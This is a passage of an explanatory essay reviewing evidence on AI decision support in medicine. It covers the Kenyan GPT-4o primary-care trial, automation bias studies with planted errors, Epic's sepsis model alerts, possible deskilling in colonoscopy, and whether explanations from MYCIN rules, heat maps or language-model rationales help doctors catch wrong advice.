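A simulation also leaves out the work of examining a patient and choosing which complaints and signs to record, because someone has already done it. The Leeds program depended on a doctor's examination in the same way. In a real clinic the patient may forget a symptom, refuse a test or be unable to pay for it, and may get worse while waiting for the result. A wrong decision in a simulation harms nobody, and the simulation ends before anyone can see whether the treatment worked.

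### A trial with patients in Kenya

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) worked with Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, to measure patient outcomes. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers rather than doctors. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to consult.

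Between April and July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, a program that used the May 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The program automatically checked the officers' notes as they typed and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which they could accept, change or ignore.

The main endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the program and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

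After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the program. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, perhaps because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the program group and 401 in the other. Neither the raw nor the adjusted figures show a reliable difference. The researchers estimated that the true effect lay between 13 fewer failures and one more failure per 1,000 patients.

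The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the treatment failure rate, from 2% to 1%. That was ambitious, since so few patients had treatment failures without the program. Penda Health also audits its clinicians regularly, so the program may have had less to correct than it would have elsewhere. Given the trial's results, a large benefit in these clinics is unlikely, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest one or to detect rare harms.

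The results for diagnosis looked better. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the program had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis, and their treatment plans were also rated higher. In an earlier quality-improvement study of about 40,000 visits to the same clinics, an almost identical tool led to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors.

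In the trial, AI improved the diagnoses that officers recorded, though Gupta's article says more broadly that it improved diagnoses. Officers could copy parts of the program's suggestions into their notes, so some of the gain may come from better-written notes. When the researchers examined several common problems separately, they found no difference in the correct use of antibiotics, or in how often officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in adults or malnutrition in children. Better-rated notes are still useful to the next clinician who sees the patient, but they are weaker evidence than a change in what officers found or did.

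Officers often failed to use good advice, as the American physicians had. The panel examined 1,000 pieces of advice that accompanied red signals, meant for critical concerns. It judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases. In most of these, officers probably relied too little on the advice, since most of it was sound.

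The trial had no machine-alone group, which would have been hard to design because GPT-4o relied on the officer to question and examine the patient and received only what she typed. GPT-4o cost about four cents per patient, so even a small benefit is worth looking for in a larger trial.

### When does the pair gain?

In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with various kinds of medical AI. They concluded that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician and an AI together rarely do better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Gupta, very probably describing the same analysis, reports that clinicians with AI performed 7 percentage points better than clinicians alone, but that fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the machine, and some did worse.

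The order of work mattered in this analysis too. Clinicians gained more when they looked at the case and the machine's output together than when they looked at one after the other, according to a summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. Everett's trial gives this some support, because the doctors who had the model's analysis from the start made better final decisions. But the 52 studies covered different machines and tasks, and the best order for reading a scan may not be the best for taking a history.

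Newer research on language models has not settled whether a doctor using a model does better than the model alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians using a model did not consistently outperform the model alone in studies that tested clinicians alone, the model alone, and both together. They called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

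The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of experiments in many fields, found that on average teams of people and AI did better than people alone but not better than AI alone. It covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, all of which had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, according to Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don’t*.

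*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* found that human-AI teams tended to do better than either member alone where people outperformed AI, and worse than AI alone where AI outperformed people. A person who outperforms the model has more to contribute and is better able to reject bad advice. When the model is stronger, a person who changes its answer is more likely to make it worse. In an August 2026 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarized by the clinical reference service epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues write that in five basic mental tasks of medicine, AI alone will probably soon provide better care than doctors who use AI. Most of the evidence for such forecasts comes from written cases, which give the model all the facts it needs.

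To do better than the machine, a doctor must be right about some patients the machine gets wrong. She must also keep her view in those cases while accepting its corrections in others. Wu and colleagues found that physicians and GPT-5.4 missed different things, so combining them could help. They also had language models check each other, and teams of models from different companies did better than models reviewing their own work. Different companies' models probably share fewer mistakes, so one is more likely to catch what another has missed. A doctor who examines the patient has a further advantage, because she may know something the program was never given.

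How much the pair can gain also depends on the kind of decision. A doctor writing a plan can add a blood test that she forgot and the machine suggested, while keeping the rest of her list. But when she has to name one diagnosis, she must choose between hers and the machine's, and she may reject the correct one. This may partly explain why GPT-4 raised scores in Goh's treatment trial but not in the diagnostic one.

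Machines helped doctors most clearly when generalists faced questions they would normally send to a specialist, and when the advice improved answers that would otherwise have scored very badly. Patients showed little measurable benefit when most would have recovered anyway, as in Nairobi, and doctors gained little when they asked the model one question and ignored much of the reply. Urging doctors to follow the advice more often would have limited benefit. If the Kenyan officers had followed every red signal the panel examined, they would have acted on 918 sound pieces of advice and 42 that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate.

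## Do doctors notice when the machine is wrong?

In the Kenyan trial, the reviewing panel had time to identify the 42 unsafe pieces of advice, while the clinical officers had to spot them with the patient in the room. Patient records rarely show how often clinicians catch wrong advice, because a doctor who followed it might have made the same mistake without it.

To separate errors caused by bad advice from those doctors would have made anyway, researchers give doctors the same cases with right advice, with wrong advice and with none. Imagine that 70 of 100 doctors recognize a bruised rib without a program. When the program lists a bruised rib first, 85 do, and when it lists a clot first, only 45 do. With the wrong advice, 55 doctors miss the diagnosis, but about 30 would have missed it without the program. Researchers measure automation bias by the difference, which here is about 25 errors.

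Researchers can plant errors in the program's advice or wait for the program to make its own. Planting them provides enough errors to analyze, but it means the researchers decide how obvious the errors are and how often they occur.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026), Qazi and colleagues planted errors in advice given to 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to judge a model's answers. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could read a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on any of them.

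Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into three of the six. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these errors as subtle and clinically significant but identifiable by a trained doctor. Three graders who did not know each doctor's group scored the answers using much the same method as in Goh's trial.

Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed version scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. On the leading diagnosis alone, the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively.

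These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw the same sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the three flawed cases was about 28 points. The doctors could also choose whether to read the recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The rest did not see its advice, so it could not have misled them.

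The trial had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether the doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. They scored 73%, close to what American doctors scored without a model in Goh's and Everett's trials, but those trials tested different doctors in a different country. The trial also had no group without the course, so although 20 hours of training did not prevent the bias, we can't tell whether it reduced it.

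Advice that is wrong half the time is also unrealistic, and may have made the doctors look more alert than they would be in practice. A doctor who has just caught an error will probably check the next answer more carefully than one who has read 50 good answers in a row. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that the bias becomes more common as automation becomes more accurate, so clinicians are less able to detect a failure when it comes. It also reports that attempts to counter the bias, such as training, prompts to verify, and letting users experience the system's failures, have had little success.

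The Pakistani group had better results when it attached a warning to each answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings came from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

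That test may have been too favourable to the warnings. The researchers inserted the errors by hand, so the three checking models were not especially likely to make the same ones. If all the models made the same mistake, as they might with a rare disease that their training texts barely mention, the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong answer.

### More right answers, and some false reliance

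Chanda, Wies and colleagues (August 2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that a program made by itself. Their system, CORA, searched dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answered a question, and displayed the passages it had used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own answer.

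The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. As in Friedman's study, some of the gain may have come from their looking at the question a second time.

Most of CORA's answers were right, so the average does not show how physicians responded to its errors. Chanda and colleagues therefore looked separately at the decisions where the physician and CORA had disagreed and one of them was right. They also divided these decisions by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

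| | Passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept her answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians kept their answer in 31 of the 48 disagreements where they had been right, so they were not simply deferring to the program. They rejected nearly every wrong answer that seemed unsupported, but accepted about two-thirds of those that seemed to have a source. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that would settle the question.

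The two figures in the bottom row are based on only 23 and 25 decisions. The physicians also judged the passages after reading CORA's answer, so those it had already partly persuaded may have been more likely to see support in them. To find out whether the passages changed anyone's mind, researchers would have to show physicians the same wrong answer with and without them.

### From heart tracings to mammograms

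Researchers had found the same tendency two decades earlier with much simpler software. In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) asked 30 trainee doctors to read electrocardiograms, tracings of the heart's electrical activity, with and without the machine's printed interpretation. When the interpretation was right, it raised the share of findings the trainees read correctly from 53% to 68%. When it was wrong, the share fell from 57% to 48%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

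On a second, clearer measure, the trainees agreed with the machine's wrong interpretation 68% of the time when they saw it, and reached the same wrong conclusion 35% of the time when they did not. The machine therefore caused only about half of these errors when the trainees saw its interpretation.

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies from medicine and other fields. Across the studies that could be pooled, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26%. Researchers in aviation had associated automation bias with people who monitor a machine while doing something else. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) also found it in people doing a single task, usually diagnosis, when the advice took a lot of mental work to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment outside medicine in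 which 2,784 people doing an annotation task were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort.

Experience gives doctors some protection against wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by level of experience.

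| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well, so checking only those cases would have hidden the effect of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. These figures somewhat overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they compare them with right suggestions instead of with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that other studies also find junior doctors more vulnerable to wrong suggestions, along with doctors working outside their specialty.

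Doctors may defer to colleagues much as they defer to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered the doctors' accuracy whichever label it carried.

Some recent studies report much smaller effects, partly because they divide by all cases, including the many in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists lost accuracy after AI advice in 0.6% of observations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked experts whether cancer cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, and wrong advice overturned a right judgement in 38 of 560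 assessments, or 7%. By the same method, wrong answers from CORA misled physicians in only 17 of 736 decisions, or 2%, but those 17 were 35% of the 48 decisions in which CORA could have misled them. A hospital can use the share of all cases to estimate how much harm to expect from a particular program, and the share of cases in which doctors could have been misled to judge how well they resist the program's errors.

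### Seven false alarms for every true one

Doctors who receive mostly false warnings tend to start ignoring them. A well-studied case is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors try to treat early with antibiotics. Epic Systems supplied the model along with its patient-record software, which many American hospitals use. The model recalculates each patient's risk throughout the hospital stay.

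*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It counted a stay as flagged if the model's score reached 6 at any point, a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
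| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised about seven false alarms for every true one. Most of the true alarms were also of little use, because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 of the flagged patients, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

The burden on ward staff could be even heavier, because one patient's score can cross the threshold many times. Wong and colleagues estimated that doctors who reassessed the patient each time would need 109 assessments to find one case of sepsis occurring within the next four hours.

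Alert fatigue sets in because there are so many false alarms that a doctor who dismisses an alert is usually right. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* that primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats.

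Epic objected that Wong's group had not tuned the model to the hospital, as a hospital should before using it. But raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would have made the model miss even more patients than the 1,709 it had already missed. Epic later revised the model.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study at Michigan, examined how much the model added to what doctors already suspected. The researchers measured how often it gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, where 50% is chance. The result was 87% with scores from the whole stay, 62% with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% with scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's accuracy apparently came from signs that doctors were already investigating an infection.

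One randomized study was more favourable. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (2022), Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues displayed Epic's sepsis alerts to doctors and pharmacists for some patients in an emergency department and hid them for others. Patients whose alerts were visible received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest. The pharmacists may have mattered as much as the score, since they also saw the alert and could prompt the doctor and prepare the drug.

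### Does regular use weaken the doctor's own skill?

A doctor can catch a program's errors only if she can still do the task herself. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for a loss of skill at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In this procedure, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen.

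After AI was introduced, the 19 doctors used it in some examinations and not in others. The researchers compared the later examinations without AI to those from the three months before the introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. The confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points was 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors who are used to the AI's marks become less attentive and less motivated when it is off. The finding got wide attention because the doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If they really had lost skill within three months, doctors who learn the procedure with AI from the start might never fully acquire that skill.

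However, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes over the same period. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and some other factors, but they could not adjust for workload or for anything they had not recorded.

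In the second period, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also lower than the 28.4% before the centres had any AI. This makes a loss of unaided skill a less convincing explanation, because it would not by itself account for a lower rate with the AI switched on. Either something else had lowered the rate, or the AI was too weak to make up for the doctors' reduced attention.

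The study therefore justifies measuring the effect properly, but it does not prove lasting harm. Researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, and then have all of them work without it. This would also show whether any decline disappears after a few weeks.

### What a doctor's review can catch

The counts that Chanda and colleagues published allow a rough estimate for one program, CORA, which was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians were right in 48 of these 92 before they saw CORA's answer, and still right in 31 afterwards. In the other 44, the physicians were also wrong at first, and none found the right answer on the second attempt. The physicians therefore ended with the right answer for about a third of CORA's errors. Even if they had never abandoned a right answer after seeing CORA's wrong one, they would have been right in only about half.

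Doctors did somewhat better in ordinary practice when they could check the finding themselves. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* followed up 988 patients in Swedish primary care whose electrocardiograms the software had read as showing one of two irregular heart rhythms. The reading was wrong for 89 of them. Doctors failed to correct 36 of these errors, and 12 patients were needlessly given anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. In another study, described in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted about a quarter of the false reports of atrial fibrillation. These doctors could inspect the tracing, whereas a doctor who receives a risk score for sepsis has nothing comparable to check.

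It also helps if the doctor makes up her mind first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view. In Everett's trial, however, doctors who saw the model's analysis first made better final decisions. Both results can be true, because Everett's model was usually right and deferring to it usually helped. A hospital that wants doctors to catch the program's mistakes may have to accept slightly worse average results.

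*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that doctors are least likely to catch an error when the program has been reliable, they have several other tasks, and their shift is ending. It also reports that they seem to defer most when the machine advises that a case is normal. Their review is therefore weakest for missed disease, where the patient may go home untreated. Their review protects better against a wrong positive finding that they can check against the patient, a scan or a tracing, although the Swedish doctors failed to catch two in five of those.

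## Do explanations help a doctor check the advice?

When a program gives a doctor only a risk score, she has no reasoning to check. One remedy is for the program to show its reasons. Suppose it lists a lung clot as the most likely cause of a man's chest pain, partly because his hospital records mention a recent operation that he never had. If the program shows that reason, the doctor can discard it instead of having to guess why the program's diagnosis differs from hers.

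Reasons may also persuade her to accept wrong advice. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to give doctors the same wrong advice with and without an explanation. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found that explanations made participants more accurate, but all the advice was correct, so the explanations could have produced this result simply by making participants more trusting.

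### What physicians asked for in 1980

MYCIN's builders valued explanations partly as a way to persuade doctors to use the program. *Methods for Generating Explanations* argues that people are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians what they would require of a consultation program. Eighty-five had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated doctors practising nearby, out of 149 who received the questionnaire.

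The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a program on a scale from -2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions came first, with an average of 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth, at -0.45. The only requirement rated lower was that the program become the standard for acceptable medical practice.

Teach and Shortliffe's survey is good evidence that these physicians wanted reasons, but the ratings do not show that they cared more about explanation than about accuracy. A physician who doesn't expect a program to be perfect may still want it to be right 95% of the time, and the questionnaire did not cover that. The physicians also did not have to choose between an accurate program without explanations and a less accurate one with them. Teach and Shortliffe nevertheless concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate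 it was. The survey also did not test whether these physicians would use explanations to catch errors.

### A rule without its medical reason

MYCIN partly met the physicians' first demand, since a doctor could type WHY and read the rule the program was using. William Clancey, a student on the project, found that reading the rule was often not enough. In April 1975, three months after joining, he wrote an essay about a short rule: if the patient is a young child, do not prescribe tetracycline. Clancey (1993) recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he knew what all the words meant but could not understand why the rule was correct.

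Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, supplied the missing steps. Tetracycline builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, and people do not want children to have blackened teeth. A doctor could not tell from the rule alone whether the drug would stain a child's teeth or kill him. If she knows the reason, she can judge when to break the rule. For example, she would accept the damage to his teeth if tetracycline were the only drug likely to save his life.

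The program had no record of these steps, so typing WHY again could not produce them. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, a rule could carry a typed justification, but the program could not examine the association any further. Clancey also found that the rules did not state that *E. coli* is a bacterium, and that the program had no record of why some rules checked the patient's age before asking about alcoholism. They checked age first so that the program would not ask whether a child was an alcoholic.

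Clancey reported that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. Some common explanations were also false. Medical students had long learned to think of bacteria as eating glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists had discredited the explanation, but the sign remained useful. A doctor who judged the advice by that explanation could have rejected a sound rule because the reason given for it was wrong.

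In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger (1981) described a rebuilt version of MYCIN that stored its classification of diseases, its network of causes, and its general strategies for deciding what to ask next separately, where MYCIN's rules had mixed them together. It also recorded medical reasons for its rules. For example, alcoholism points to the pneumococcus because alcoholics may breathe in their own secretions, which carry bacteria from the mouth to the lungs.

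In a sample session about a four-year-old boy with double vision, NEOMYCIN asked whether he had signs of trouble in one specific area of the brain. Its strategy was to ask a question that would distinguish between two possible diseases, here a brain abscess, which stays in one place, and chronic meningitis, which does not. MYCIN could print the rule behind a question, but it did not store a strategy like this one. However, Clancey and Letsinger built NEOMYCIN to teach medical students and did not test whether its explanations helped doctors reject wrong advice.

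### Heat maps and biased advice

A model trained on images calculates a result, such as the probability of pneumonia, from the brightness of each pixel through a long series of other numbers. It has no rule to print, so the usual explanation is a heat map, a coloured overlay on the scan. In one common method, software estimates how much the probability would change if each part of the image changed slightly, then colours the parts with the largest effect.

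A heat map explains less than a MYCIN rule because it shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not what the model detected there. Colour over the base of a lung could mean that the model responded to pneumonia, fluid from heart failure, or a shadow with no medical meaning. The doctor has to interpret the colour herself, and she will probably choose the interpretation that fits the diagnosis on the screen.

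Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested heat maps with both good and bad advice. They gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. The clinicians first worked without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from ordinary models and from deliberately biased ones. About half, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

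| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | -11.3 points | -9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the harm from biased advice by only about 2 points, a difference that Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. They may have helped slightly, but clinicians who saw them still did much worse than they had without AI.

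According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps showed that a biased model was responding to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed colour on the bones could have questioned their relevance to pneumonia. But each clinician saw only a few cases and had to infer from a patch of colour that the model had learned to recognize old age.

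Jabbour's group tested one kind of explanation in 2023, and later research has not shown that heat maps do much better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with its predictions, then to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps, though this last increase could have been due to chance. In another, 97 clinicians said in a survey that they understood and trusted heat maps, but the survey could not show whether their trust was justified.

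The review also describes an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts. They rated counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to change its answer, above two kinds of heat map for understanding, trust and satisfaction. These explanations might help a doctor spot a fault. For example, if an X-ray became "healthy" only when the software made the bones denser, the doctor could see that the model was relying on bone density. But the experiment did not show that doctors would catch more errors.

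### Persuasive and faithful reasons

Unlike a heat map, a language model can generate an explanation in full sentences, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached the diagnosis. If the trainee asks why it listed a lung clot, the answer might include the sharp pain on breathing in and the fast pulse. The model generates this answer the same way it generated the diagnosis, by predicting one word after another.

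A rationale is persuasive if it makes the reader more likely to accept the answer, and faithful if the factors it mentions are the ones that led the model to that answer. MYCIN's explanations were faithful because the program printed the rules it had applied. A language model's rationale can be persuasive because it makes medical sense, yet omit the factors that led to the answer.

Everett's trial shows how this could happen. The model often repeated the diagnoses that doctors had entered first, and a rationale for such a list could have cited the patient's symptoms without mentioning the doctor's opinion. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and others in which models similarly justified answers afterwards without mentioning the information that had led to them.

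An explanation that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer can still help a doctor, because she can check its medical claims. If it says that a patient had surgery last month, she can ask him. Writing in a structured format may also improve the model's answer. When Bokov's group had eight language models write second opinions on difficult cases, a structured format raised the average score for seven of them, although the choice of model made more difference than the format.

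Doctors may accept the rationale without checking it. Bokov and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Umerenkov and others, in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained nontrivial errors.

Cited sources may have the same effect. In Chanda's study of CORA, the dermatology program, physicians whose first answer was right rejected nearly all the wrong answers that seemed unsupported, but only about a third of those that seemed to have a source. A citation helps a doctor catch a wrong answer only if she has the time and knowledge to check whether it supports that answer.

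Explanations sometimes help people reach the right answer even when the AI is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a 2025 study of people without medical training reading radiology reports, found tasks where readers were wrong at first but switched to the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation for its own wrong answer. The physicians in Chanda's study did not correct themselves when they and CORA were both wrong. Those physicians were answering multiple-choice questions, so the difference may come from the task as much as from the readers or the explanations.

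A confidence statement in a model's own text, such as "95% certain", is part of its explanation and may be no more faithful than the rest to how the model reached its answer. In the 2026 trial of behavioural nudges, doctors scored higher with warnings that came from outside the model's answer, without receiving a fuller medical argument.

### Reasons or test results?

Some researchers conclude that doctors should rely on how well a program has performed in tests. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanation methods were unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They thought rigorous testing, including at hospitals that had not supplied the training data, was a more direct way to make a model safe. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box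 algorithms?*, made a philosophical case that a doctor can be justified in believing a result from a reliable process, even if nobody can follow every step.

Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, although nobody fully understands how. The best evidence for MYCIN's advice also came from a test, the meningitis study, in which judges rated its prescriptions without seeing any of its rules.

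But a test result describes a group of patients. If a program is right for 90 patients in 100, the trainee still does not know whether hers is one of the other ten. She could not detect the false record of an operation from the program's accuracy figure, but she could notice it at once if the program displayed its reason. Durán and Jongsma accepted that reliability alone does not justify acting on a result, and that the doctor must still consider what is desirable for her patient. Explanations may also matter in law, because one legal test is whether a doctor can independently review the basis for the advice.

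Supporters of testing can reply that Jabbour's heat maps did concern the individual patient, and clinicians still followed the biased advice. This reply is strong for heat maps but weaker for a program that states in plain words the facts it used, because a doctor can compare those facts with what she knows about the patient.

Explanations also help people who examine many of them before a program reaches the clinic. A patch of colour over one patient's bones is easy to overlook, but a developer who found it in nearly every patient over 80 would suspect that the model had learned to recognize age. A hospital could find the same fault by comparing the model's accuracy in older and younger patients, if someone thought to group them by age.

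Test results have to reach the doctor in a form she will use. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes three experiments in which participants classified tissue samples, and concludes that warnings reduced their tendency to adopt an AI's bias. The diseases and everything else in the task were fictitious, so participants had no medical knowledge to rely on. A warning may work differently on a doctor who already has a diagnosis in mind.

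The test also has to measure what matters in practice. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues asked 37 physicians to rate case analyses written by language models and by other physicians. The physicians rated models with higher benchmark scores as more capable, but their ratings rose less with each further gain in score. They may have failed to notice real improvements, or the benchmarks may have rewarded improvements that matter little in a consultation. Xu and colleagues emphasized the limits of the benchmarks.

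Patients may not demand an explanation for every diagnosis. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), members of two citizens' juries saw little need for an explanation when an AI system diagnosed a stroke, because doctors did not normally give one. Some still wanted an explanation that would help patients reduce their risk of another stroke. They also worried that doctors would rely too much on a fully automated system and lose skills.

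By 1993 Clancey no longer thought that a justification could prove a rule correct, because people can find any number of reasons for or against one. He wrote that in hindsight he would have given MYCIN to medical students and challenged them to defeat it with new cases from the clinic and explain why it failed.

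## How should a doctor weigh the machine's suggestion?

A doctor who knows how a program performed in tests can treat its suggestion like a blood test result, which rarely settles a diagnosis but should raise or lower her confidence in it. If the trainee's program has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% for clots in the lung, it flags 90 of every 100 patients with a clot and 10 of every 100 without one. A flag is therefore nine times as common among patients with a clot as among those without, so its likelihood ratio is 9.

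To apply the ratio, she turns her own estimate into odds, which are the chance that the patient has a clot divided by the chance that he does not. An estimate of 30% becomes 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem is a single multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A flag raises a doctor's estimate of the chance of a clot from 2% to about 16%, or from 30% to about 79%. The same output should therefore leave her doubtful about the first patient and fairly convinced about the second. A missing flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, or one-ninth, and lowers an estimate of 30% to 4.5%.

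### Counting the same finding twice

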